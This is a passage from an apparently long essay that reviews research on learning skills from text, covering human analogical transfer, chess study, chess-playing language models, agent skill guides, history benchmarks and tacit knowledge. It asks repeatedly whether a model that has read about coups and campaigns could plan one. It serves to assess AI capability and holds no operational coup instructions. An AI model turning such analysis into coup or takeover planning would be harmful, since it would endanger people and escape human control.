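The best results came from a method that used hardly any knowledge of precedents. In simulated interaction, people play the parties and deal with each other as the parties might, and their decision becomes the forecast. Armstrong reports that these forecasts were right 62% of the time. The players don't have to be experts, and he thinks experts might even do worse, because they may struggle to set aside their own view of the situation.

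Merely imagining the other side's position did not work. Green and Armstrong asked 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to put themselves in the parties' shoes for nine conflicts. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%. Green and Armstrong argue that the parties to a conflict act, react and change in ways too complicated for one person to work out by thinking. If so, a first-timer has reason to rehearse with other people as well as read.

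### Remembering the right story at the right moment

The structured method works partly because somebody tells the expert to search for precedents, but a general in the middle of a campaign has to think of it himself. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed that people often fail to do this unprompted.

One study of this question used a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten finds this without help.

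In one of the experiments, students first memorised three stories. In one story, a general attacks a fortress whose roads are mined so that a large force would set off the mines but small groups can pass safely. He splits up his army and sends the groups along different roads to arrive together. The other two stories had nothing to do with the tumour puzzle. When Gick and Holyoak hinted that one of the stories might help, 92% of the students solved the puzzle. Without the hint, 20% did.

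The groups were small (12 students with the hint and 15 without), but the difference was very large. Most of the students without the hint didn't use a nearly perfect precedent they had memorized shortly before. Knowing a precedent doesn't ensure that a person will think of it when it applies, and the claim that a well-read first-timer starts ahead depends on both.

In a follow-up, *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to make the story come to mind. Asking students to summarise a single story, or giving them its principle in words or in a diagram, hardly helped. Asking them to describe what two such stories had in common worked much better, and the students who described it well were the most likely to solve the new puzzle. The stated principle and the diagram also became useful when students had two stories. The likely reason is that comparing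 two stories helps people notice that small forces can meet at a target from several sides, instead of just remembering soldiers and roads.

In a 1999 experiment, Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson tested the idea in business negotiation, which is closer to the work of a general. Management students read two cases that used a strategy called the contingent contract. For example, if a seller is sure the goods will arrive on time and the buyer doubts it, they can agree on a lower price for late delivery. Some students gave advice on each case separately, and others compared the two. All of them then bargained face to face in a new situation. Those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy, though both groups had read the same cases.

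Their longer paper, *Learning and Transfer* (2003), also found that comparing cases worked better than studying them separately, and that more guidance in making the comparison led more people to use the strategy in live bargaining. These people were first-timers with the strategy, and reading improved what they did. But the strategy was simple, and they already knew how to hold a conversation about money. As at Cajamarca, reading gave them an idea they could act on with skills they had. The experiments also tested people soon after the reading, so they don't show how much of the benefit would last until a crisis years later.

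In *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (2009), a later paper by the same group with Kenneth Forbus, people who compared two negotiation cases became better at recalling situations from their own past that shared the same structure. So comparing new cases when the need arises can make old knowledge easier to recall, and a general who studied history long ago might benefit from reading about two relevant campaigns and comparing them on the way to the war. This makes Cicero's story about Lucullus easier to believe.

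People also remember the wrong precedents. In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich gave students an imaginary international crisis and asked what the United States should do. He varied details that had no bearing on the decision. One version recalled the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in a hall named after Winston Churchill, while another recalled Vietnam. Students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention than those who read the second. A reader who knows many precedents has more good ones to draw on, but also more that seem to fit because of irrelevant similarities.

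Practice seems to help people tell precedents that fit from ones that only look similar. Laura Novick (1988), in *Analogical Transfer, Problem Similarity, and Expertise*, found that students who were better at mathematics more often reused a method from an earlier problem with the same underlying structure. Weaker students were more easily misled by an earlier problem that only looked similar. If the same is true of war, someone who has only read about it is worse than a veteran at choosing among precedents they both know.

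### Studying chess alone

Chess players can study alone for thousands of hours, and a rating system measures how well they play. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Chess Expertise*, Neil Charness and colleagues (2005) surveyed two samples, totaling about 400 tournament players, on how much time they had spent on different chess activities. In both samples, serious solitary study predicted a player's rating better than tournament play or lessons did. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of solitary study in their first ten years of serious chess, nearly five times as much as players of intermediate strength.

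Solitary chess study is practice that uses written records as its material, so this result does not show that books beat experience. In a typical exercise, the student takes a game between two masters, covers the next move, decides what to play, and then looks. If the master played something else, the student tries to work out why. In an evening, a student can make and check more hard decisions than come up in a week of tournament games, where opponents may not even punish the mistakes. This kind of study has much more in common with Polybius's third way than with reading a history from beginning to end.

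The players estimated their hours from memory, and talented players may study more because it goes well for them. All the activities together accounted for only about 40% of the differences in rating. In a 2007 study of 104 Argentinian players, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that one player needed eight times as much practice as another to reach master level. Every player in Charness's samples also played in tournaments, so his study can't show how strong somebody would be after 5,000 hours with books and no games.

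A person can read history partly the way a chess player reads games. In *The Pretesting Effect* (2009), Lindsey Richland, Nate Kornell and Liche Kao had some students try to answer questions about a text before reading it. These students mostly got the answers wrong, but they still did better on a later test than students who had spent the extra time reading. So a reader who stops before a battle and commits to a prediction of how it will go will probably learn more than one who reads straight through.

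Readers who already know how an event ended also tend to think the ending was obvious. Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how the war ended judged that ending more likely than people who weren't told. Knowing the ending also changed which facts they thought mattered. An officer who has read about a hundred battles this way may have learned to explain the results without ever testing whether he could have predicted them.

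Past chess games are easier to learn from than past military campaigns because a student can test the alternatives. The score of a chess game records every move, so a student who prefers a different one can set up the pieces and see within minutes where it leads. The history of a campaign records a few of the commander's decisions, usually in the words of someone who knew how it ended. Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if the commander had crossed the river a day earlier, so a student of war may keep a wrong idea for an entire career.

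## What does a model learn from text: descriptions, or how to act?

A chess student can test herself against the score of a game by guessing each move before she reads it. Pretraining teaches a language model in a similar way, by making it predict the next piece of a text and then correcting it, so what the model learns depends on what tends to come next. In a *transcript*, which records each step in order, that is often somebody's next action. In a *description*, which tells what happened and why, it is usually the next part of a story.

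### Predicting a move and predicting a story

Suppose a chess record shows White moving a pawn two squares, Black doing the same, and White bringing out a knight to attack Black's pawn. The next entry is Black's reply. A model in training gives a probability to every possible continuation, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the real one. If it gave Black's actual reply 60%, the penalty is −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.7 bits. If it gave that reply only 1%, the penalty is about 6.6 bits, and training corrects the model more strongly.

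To keep its penalties low over millions of games, the model has to track where the pieces are, which moves the rules allow, and which of those a player is likely to choose. A model that can do this can also play. A program makes the move the model rates most likely, adds the opponent's reply to the record, and runs the model again to predict the next move.

Suppose a history of a battle reads "After a long hesitation, the general ordered his men to" and continues "cross at the ford upstream". Training penalizes a model that predicted "retreat", so histories also train models to predict decisions. But the chapter may be called "Triumph at the Ford", and the historian probably mentioned the ford two pages earlier because he knew it would matter. The model can therefore predict the decision from clues that the general never had.

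The book also leaves out most of the information the general had, such as how deep the water was and which officers he trusted, and few of its words report decisions. The record of a chess game with 40 moves a side consists almost entirely of 80 decisions, while much of the training on a history goes into predicting descriptive words, such as "long" before "hesitation".

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well can require understanding. His example is a detective novel that names the culprit on the last page. To predict the name, a model has to work out who did it. By the same argument, a model that could predict in detail how unfamiliar campaigns went would have to know a lot about war. This seems right, but it doesn't show how close training brings a model to that ability when the text contains easier clues. Histories probably contain such clues, because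 historians, unlike detective novelists, rarely try to hide the outcome.

Transcripts also have a weakness, because training corrects the model toward the move the player made, even if that move was a blunder. A model trained on the games of average players learns to predict average moves. A chess engine (a program that calculates far ahead) can remedy this by grading every move in every position, but no comparable program exists for grading a general's decisions.

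### What kind of text history has left

Most writing about coups, campaigns and business ventures is description, produced after the event by historians, journalists and memoirists. Coup plotters have good reasons to write down as little as possible at the time.

Some transcripts do exist. Armies keep war diaries and logs of signals. President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings where he and his advisers debated how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. After the energy company Enron collapsed, American regulators published hundreds of thousands of its emails. But a log of orders is a less complete record than a chess score, from which anyone can reconstruct the whole position at every move.

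Programming has left much better records. Public archives hold successive versions of many programs, often with tests that show whether each version worked. This is probably one reason language models are better at programming than at most other work.

History has also left far fewer examples than chess. Powell and Thyne's updated data includes 491 coup attempts, whereas chess researchers use millions of games. Even with a perfect transcript of every coup attempt, a model would have to rely on what it had learned from other kinds of text, such as accounts of negotiations, office politics and police work.

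### Chess models that learned from game records

Chess lets us compare models that learned from different kinds of text, because people have written thousands of books about it and recorded millions of games. It also has a good measure of skill, the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to take about three-quarters of the points in their games. Ratings from different websites and tests are not interchangeable, though, and those from the chess site Lichess tend to be higher than official ones.

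In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on 16 million game records from Lichess. The records contained only moves in chess notation, not the rules, and the model learned to predict the next character. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal, and it won 64% of games against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish, rated roughly 1300.

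The model had not simply memorised games, since all 100 games in a sample of its play differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn. Karvonen also trained simple classifiers to read the position off the model's internal activity. The best got 99.6% of the squares right, against 75% for a network with random weights. He then deleted a piece from this internal board without changing the written record of the game. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. Learning to predict moves had apparently led the model to represent something like a board internally and use it to choose its moves.

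Another of Karvonen's experiments shows a drawback of learning by imitation. When games started after 20 random moves, the model's win rate fell from about 70% to 17%. Karvonen suggests that a record full of random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. He had found that the model estimates the players' skill, and when he strengthened its internal signal for "skilled", the win rate in these games rose to 43%. The model could play better than it did, but learning to predict moves had trained it to play like the people in the record. If the same holds for written history, a model's first guess about what to do in a crisis may resemble what people typically did in similar crises, and many of those people failed.

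Training on graded moves gives much stronger play. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 10 million Lichess games and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate every legal move in 530 million positions from them, which would have taken a single computer process about 24 years. They trained a model of 270 million weights (small by today's standards) to predict these evaluations. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level, without looking ahead itself, though Stockfish had looked ahead to produce the evaluations it learned from.

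### General chatbots at the chessboard

General language models have presumably been trained on much of the chess literature on the internet, including opening manuals and commentaries on famous games, but for years this did little to help them play. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, a web page that tests chatbots, describes early runs in which they could comment sensibly on their moves but won no games against an opponent that moved at random.

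GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general OpenAI model from 2023, was an exception and played at a rating of around 1700. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) attributes this to the model predicting the next move directly, without reasoning in words. People got this result by giving the model a game record to continue, as in Karvonen's experiment. OpenAI has not described what that model was trained on, but Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that GPT-4's training text included chess games in standard notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. So the exception may show how much a model can learn from game transcripts even when they are a small part of its training text.

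More recent models write out long chains of working before they answer, and their chess has improved a lot. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated its best model, OpenAI's o3 at a low effort setting, at about 758, slightly above the average human player on the scale it used. By October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen) had measured 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each played 32 games against engines of various strengths, with ratings matched to the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730 and the median FIDE master (two titles lower) has 2470. The two papers use different scales, so the difference between 758 and 2201 doesn't measure the improvement, but language models have gone from failing to beat random moves to playing like strong amateurs.

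The improvement probably comes more from training in reasoning than from additional text about chess, since *LLM CHESS* found that better reasoning models generally played better. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test what caused it.

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a model that separates playing from explaining. It joins a general language model with about 3 billion weights to Leela, a chess network that learned largely by playing against itself and cannot explain its moves. The language model first learned to answer questions about the position from Leela's internal activity. It then wrote explanations of its moves in repeated rounds of training, with the chess engine Stockfish filtering out bad ones, and its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. When the researchers replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces, the language model's rating after the first round fell to 514, the same as that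 of a model that lost all 32 of its games. Most of the skill evidently came from Leela.

QUEEN was about 600 points stronger at chess than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse at describing chess ideas. On a scale from 1 to 5 for correct use of concepts such as forks and pins, QUEEN scored 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and Sol 3.61. Sol was the judge and may have favoured its own answers. But Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN, even though it lost to QUEEN badly at chess, so a good explanation of a move is weak evidence of good play.

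Small differences in accuracy add up over a whole game. In ordinary positions, Gemini avoided a serious mistake on 89% of moves and QUEEN on 97%. Over 40 moves, that is about four mistakes for Gemini and one for QUEEN. On tactical puzzles, which take only a few moves, Gemini played flawlessly 67% of the time and QUEEN 69%. Puzzle scores are also a poor guide to a human player's rating. In Epoch AI's human comparison for *Chess Puzzles*, a player rated 1700 solved 9 of 19 puzzles and one rated 2000 solved 8 of 20. A campaign is more like a game than a puzzle, because its commander has to avoid serious mistakes many times in a row.

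The newest models have only rough ratings, from the website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, is rated 1864 after 14 games at medium effort. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released the same month, is rated 1783 after only four games, with a plausible range of 1410 to 2156. These ratings are too rough to show whether the newest models play better or worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Maia, a program trained only to predict the moves of human club players, is rated 1816 on the same list.

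| Player | Where the chess skill came from | Rating | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's model | 16 million game records | Beats an engine rated about 1300 in 64% of games | Games against Stockfish |
| Model from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* | 530 million positions graded by an engine | 2895 | Lichess, fast games |
| QUEEN (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Chess network joined to a language model | 2697 | 32 games, Lichess scale |
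| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Bhaskar and colleagues) | General training | 2201 | 32 games, Lichess scale |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Bhaskar and colleagues) | General training | 2071 | 32 games, Lichess scale |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort (*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*) | General training | 1864 | 14 games, estimated Lichess scale |

Chess is an imperfect way to compare learning from descriptions with learning from transcripts, because general models have read both and nobody outside the companies knows in what proportion. The two strongest specialist models also learned from an engine or a self-taught network, and only Karvonen's learned from game records alone. A cleaner test would give the same model one kind of text and then the other.

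### A language from one grammar book

Researchers have come close to that test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. Almost no Kalamang is on the internet, so a language model learns practically none of it during training. But a linguist has written a grammar of Kalamang, which contains both explanations of how the language works and example sentences with English translations.

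Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), asked language models to translate new sentences using material from a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much its spelling overlapped with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, did about as well as the person. This appears to be a clear case of a model learning a skill by reading.

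In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which part of a grammar book helps a language model translate. They gave a model either the book's translated examples or its explanations, and almost all of the improvement came from the examples. An ordinary translation program trained on the examples did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

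Grammatical information helped more when the task was about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is correct. As in chess, examples of a task taught the model to do it, while explanations were more useful for talking about it. The models date from 2024, though, and a stronger one might learn more from the explanations, as a human linguist certainly can.

### Which documents a model draws on

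A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, but nobody can see directly which documents each piece of knowledge came from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 5 million documents sampled from their training text. For each answer a model gave, they estimated how much each document had made that answer more or less likely.

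For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the same documents tended to matter for many questions of the same type. These documents often gave a formula or computer code for solving that type of question, but rarely contained the answer itself.

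The models seem to have learned a method from documents that demonstrated it, then applied it to numbers those documents didn't contain. This is good evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat what it has read. It also suggests that models learn how to do something from documents that work through it. But the estimates of influence are approximate, and school mathematics is very different from commanding an army.

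### Naming the right strategy and failing to carry it out

If models learn facts and methods from partly different texts, they could learn to talk about something without learning to do it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this by asking seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to recognise examples of it, write one, or edit a text to fit it.

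The failure rate was 55% for recognising examples and 40% for writing and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the 55% so that pure guessing would give 100%, so it corresponds to wrong answers on a little over a quarter of the items. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

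Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, tested two of OpenAI's smaller models on a problem closer to business, in which two cafés in a seaside resort compete on price and location. The problem is a version of Harold Hotelling's 1929 economic model. Three of the eight questions asked the AI models to work backwards from market data, for example to infer a rival's costs from its prices. For these three, another AI model judged separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. A human grader checked a quarter of all the scores in the study and agreed with nearly every one.

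With no special instructions, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of its 27 answers and applied it correctly in none. Singh also tried four kinds of extra instruction, and across all five conditions the model identified the principle in 37 of 135 answers and applied it in one.

The newer GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, identified the principle in 10 of 27 answers and applied it in 5. When Singh told it to state its principles, make predictions from them and only then decide, both counts were 7 of 27. Singh concludes that the gap closed completely, but the counts became equal partly because the model identified the right principle less often. Singh's table also still lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 of 27 answers, under these instructions. Presumably those 4 answers named the right principle but misapplied it, while others got the right result without naming it.

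The two models still differ greatly in the simplest comparison, where correct application rose from 0% to 19% without any special help. Both models come from one company, and 27 answers is a small sample. But the result at least suggests that correct application depends on how a company trains a model, and that it can improve within a few months.

The gap between describing how to act and doing it is harder to see in stronger models. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct and apply famous investors' written decision procedures. Warren Buffett, for example, rejects any company outside the fields he understands, and he has said that pharmaceuticals are outside them. An analysis in his style that goes on to discuss a drug company's share price has failed to follow his procedure, however well it reads.

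Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 by an overall measure on questions about reconstructing a procedure. When Chen and Qu checked the procedures step by step, the best models got about 77% of the steps right, and between 57% and 62% when they had to apply a procedure to a new scenario. Chen and Qu call these results preliminary, and their overall measure used different judges for different models. Still, it seems that anyone who reads a model's fluent account of what a great investor or general would do is likely to overrate how well the model would do the same thing.

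### Giving an agent a manual

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. Many companies now give their agents written guides called skills, which contain instructions for a kind of task and sometimes worked examples or code. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these guides, compares them to human procedural memory, the memory for how to do things.

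*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these guides help. The researchers collected 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours, from fields such as finance, science and software. They tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, with and without guides that people had written for that kind of task. An automatic test checked whether each attempt succeeded.

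The guides raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, rose from 51.5% to 67.3% in the best set-up. So models succeed more often when they read the right instructions just before acting. About half of the attempts still failed, and Li and colleagues found that the agent had often opened the guide before failing.

These figures probably overstate the benefit in ordinary work. While assembling the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the guides made no measurable difference. The guides also contain code that an agent can run, and running it is different from learning a skill from an explanation.

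Guides raised the success rate by 28.8 percentage points in natural science, but by only 11.6 in software and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think guides help most in fields where the pretraining data contained few written procedures. If they are right, a good guide to an unusual kind of task could help a model a lot, provided someone who knows how to do the task has written one.

In three set-ups, agents wrote their own guides before attempting the task, and their success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no guides. According to Jiang and colleagues, an earlier version of the benchmark found a loss of only 1.3 points. Some of the loss came from agents that never opened their guides, or that spent effort on writing them that they needed for the task. But some guides contained errors stated with confidence. This counts against the idea that a model has already absorbed the necessary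 know-how from its reading and only needs to write it out.

Another experiment shows what can help a model act on a written guide. In *Think with Skills*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to that of a medical student who has memorised descriptions of operations but still needs clinical training. They used Qwen3.5-35B, an open model of modest size, and always gave it the human-written guides.

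With the guides alone, the model succeeded on 35% of the SkillsBench tasks. When Zhou and colleagues told it to turn the guides into a detailed step-by-step plan before starting, it succeeded on 45%. They then trained it on about 900 examples in which a stronger model had read guides, written such a plan and successfully carried it out, and the success rate rose to 60%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62%, though that last gain is less than two tasks out of 87.

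The smaller model was trained on transcripts of a stronger model's successful work, which brought it up to the level of the stronger model, which scored 61.7% in the same set-up. Zhou and colleagues removed the benchmark's own guides from the training material, so the model had not seen them in advance. But they did not test the trained model without guides, so it may have become better at such tasks in general rather than at using what it reads. The paper is a work in progress from the phone maker Honor, and nobody seems to have repeated the result.

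*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the set of SkillsBench tasks has changed over time, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

These tests, both the ones comparing what models can state with what they can apply and the ones of written guides, don't include the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in *SkillsBench* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newest model Chen and Qu tested is GPT-5.5. The chess ratings for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are based on a handful of games.

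*SkillBuffBench*, a benchmark that Oxford researchers announced in November 2026, is meant to cover the leading models of several companies. It also addresses a weakness of the existing evidence, which comes almost entirely from tests where a person has already picked the right guide for the task. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose a guide from its library, much as Gick and Holyoak's students had to think of the right story without a hint. The project has so far published its design but no results.

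## How much of the know-how was ever written down?

People who knew the tasks wrote the guides that helped agents in those tests. Nobody has written guides for most of what people have learned to do. The argument that a model is not a first-timer depends on the know-how being in its training text and on the model having learned it.

### What models know about the past

Language models do very well on school history. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo got 95.8% right on a widely used set of high-school questions about world history, according to Hauser, Kondor and colleagues in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024). They then tried specialist questions from Seshat, a databank of facts about more than 600 past societies, recorded by historians and research assistants. For each of about 36,000 entries, they asked a model whether a society had a certain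 feature, such as writing, in a certain period. The model could answer "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent", where "inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

In August 2024 the best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. The score averages a model's accuracy on each of the four answers, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the most common one. When only "present" and "absent" counted, the best score was 63.2%, against 50% for guessing, so the models' errors went beyond confusing evidence with inference. GPT-4 Turbo did no better on warfare (45.5%) than on history in general.

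It also did worse on the period from 1500 onwards (38.7%) than on 8000 to 6000 BC (55.3%), though people have written far more about the later period. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models do well on early societies because historians know little about them, and do worse on later ones because those societies are more complex.

These models are old now, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page still lists only seven, the top three from 2024. Newer tests have also found weak spots. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), a paper about testing models on Polish school history exams, cites a 2025 benchmark by Mathieu Chartier and colleagues, which confirmed that models do worse on material from outside the English-speaking world, including French material.

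*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and a marking scheme for each, with about 27 criteria on average. On the main tasks, which were explaining terms, setting out facts and reasoning from evidence, the best model earned 28% of the marks and half of the models earned less than 15%. One model scored 87% for writing an examination essay in the old style.

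Even a good answer may miss many of 27 criteria, so a score of 28% does not mean that most of the answer was wrong. The comparison with about 20 history professors and doctoral students is more informative. The best models were competitive with them on reasoning and essays, but were far worse at explaining terms or stating facts than historians who could consult reference works. Almost all the models were also bad at reconciling conflicting accounts, which is a large part of learning from a disputed event. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers. A version of it was among the models tested, but its marks agreed fairly well with those of historians on a sample of answers.

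Models do poorly on specialist questions partly because they learn badly what few people have written about. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that a model was more likely to answer a question correctly when more documents in its training text mentioned the people and things in the question, and that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that they would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them. Models have improved greatly since then. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, still treats the loss and distortion of rarely mentioned knowledge as an open problem, and adds that the usual tests tend to hide it.

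This matters for coups because people have written about them very unevenly. Thousands of documents describe the 1973 coup that brought Augusto Pinochet to power in Chile, but a failed barracks revolt in a small country may have left only a few newspaper reports, perhaps in a language with little text online. So a model can have read about nearly every coup but learned much about only a few dozen.

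A model can also work from documents it is given instead of from memory. The programmer and writer Willison (2025) notes that historians who hand original documents to a model are using it differently from people who ask it to recall facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* also found that looking documents up reduced the problem. In *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 18.6% of a set of hard research questions in history, and 28.5% when it worked as part of an agent with tools for searching archives, translating and reading images. But Gao and colleagues found that looking things up helped less than telling a model to answer as a historian would. They attribute this to the scarcity of good ancient sources in the collections that the models could search. Most of what lies in the world's archives has never been scanned, so models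 can't look it up.

### What the writers left out

Even a model that knew every published account perfectly would be missing a lot. Plotters write down little at the time, so the planning of a coup usually reaches the record only through trials, confessions and memoirs, where everyone telling the story has reasons to slant it.

Abandoned attempts are even harder to find. The Cline Center's registry lists a conspiracy only if somebody discovered it. A colonel who considers a coup but decides that the garrison would not follow him leaves no record. His judgement may be the most useful part of the episode, because plotters seem to owe much of their success to picking the right moment. Similarly, people rarely write books about the companies they decided not to start.

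Losers also leave fewer accounts. Most of what anyone knows about the First Punic War comes from Polybius, who lived for years among the Roman elite. He had read Philinus, a historian who favoured Carthage, and complained about Philinus's bias. Philinus's book is lost, so modern readers have the complaint but not his account of the war.

People also supply reasons after the event. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff, readers judged the ending of a war more likely once they knew it. When he asked some of them to answer as they would have without knowing, they gave much the same inflated estimates. In another study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were during President Nixon's coming visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later had to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they really had to events they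 believed had happened.

A general who writes his memoirs ten years after a victory probably gives reasons for his decisions that he didn't have at the time, even if he is honest. A model trained on the memoirs may then learn those reasons.

It might help to train a model only on text from before the event, so that it could not know the ending. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on how probable they rated the right answer, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers. No model was fully persuasive, though the results showed progress. The study did not cover military or political decisions, so it doesn't show whether a model without hindsight would give better advice.

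In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examine a related problem, how organisations learn from rare events. They argue that what happened is only one of the things that could have happened, so an organisation that studies only the actual outcome learns from a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative sample. They suggest also studying near misses and imagined alternatives. Airlines, for example, can learn from near-collisions, which are much more common than collisions. But March and his colleagues point out that a near-collision is evidence both of danger and of the pilots' ability to handle it, and people may pick whichever interpretation they prefer.

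This changes how we should count a model's reading. A model may have read hundreds of books about the Cuban missile crisis. Together, they can teach it more about what people wanted and feared than any single book could, but they all describe one crisis with one outcome.

A model does have one advantage here, since it can read masses of minor reports that no human expert has time for. It would gain most in fields where people record their near misses, such as aviation, which has official systems for reporting them. It would gain less in a field like coup plotting, which has no such systems.

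### Know-how that people could not put into words

Some know-how is missing from the record because the people who had it could not explain it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. For instance, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Knowledge that its holders cannot or do not put into words is called *tacit*.

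The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science is about the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, interviewed the scientists there, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

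Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished papers and internal reports. Those who did succeed had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one, and many of them failed after the first visit and had to go back.

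In an interview with Physics Today, Collins explained one of the failures. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or the laser would not work. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram sensibly stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

Written instructions could also mislead people. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimates that the first laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 by not knowing this.

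Not all of this know-how was tacit in Polanyi's sense. Scientists were competing, and some deliberately held things back. One of the inventors' colleagues told Collins that an article always shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. In other cases the experts had not noticed what mattered, or did not understand their own machine. One expert had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Collins also admits that somebody might one day build the laser from publications alone. He mentions a newer article with scale drawings and part numbers, though a laboratory following it still began by telephoning its writers.

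Once somebody notices that the wire has to be short, they can say so in one sentence, and anyone can now read that sentence in an interview. Know-how that people withheld or overlooked can therefore be recorded years later, and a model trained today may know things about this laser that its builders learned by trial and error. A model facing a new machine, or a new government to overthrow, would not have that benefit, because nobody has yet found out which details matter.

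Collins himself thinks a deeper kind of tacit knowledge exists. According to Taber's (2013) review of his later work, Collins locates some know-how in society as a whole and believes that people can draw on it because they live in that society, while machines cannot. He made this argument in 2010, before the rise of language models, which have learned a good deal about social conventions from text. The argument is easier to defend for knowledge that is never written down, such as which officers in a particular regiment would refuse an order this week, but a human outsider would lack that knowledge too.

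### A trial with novices in a laboratory

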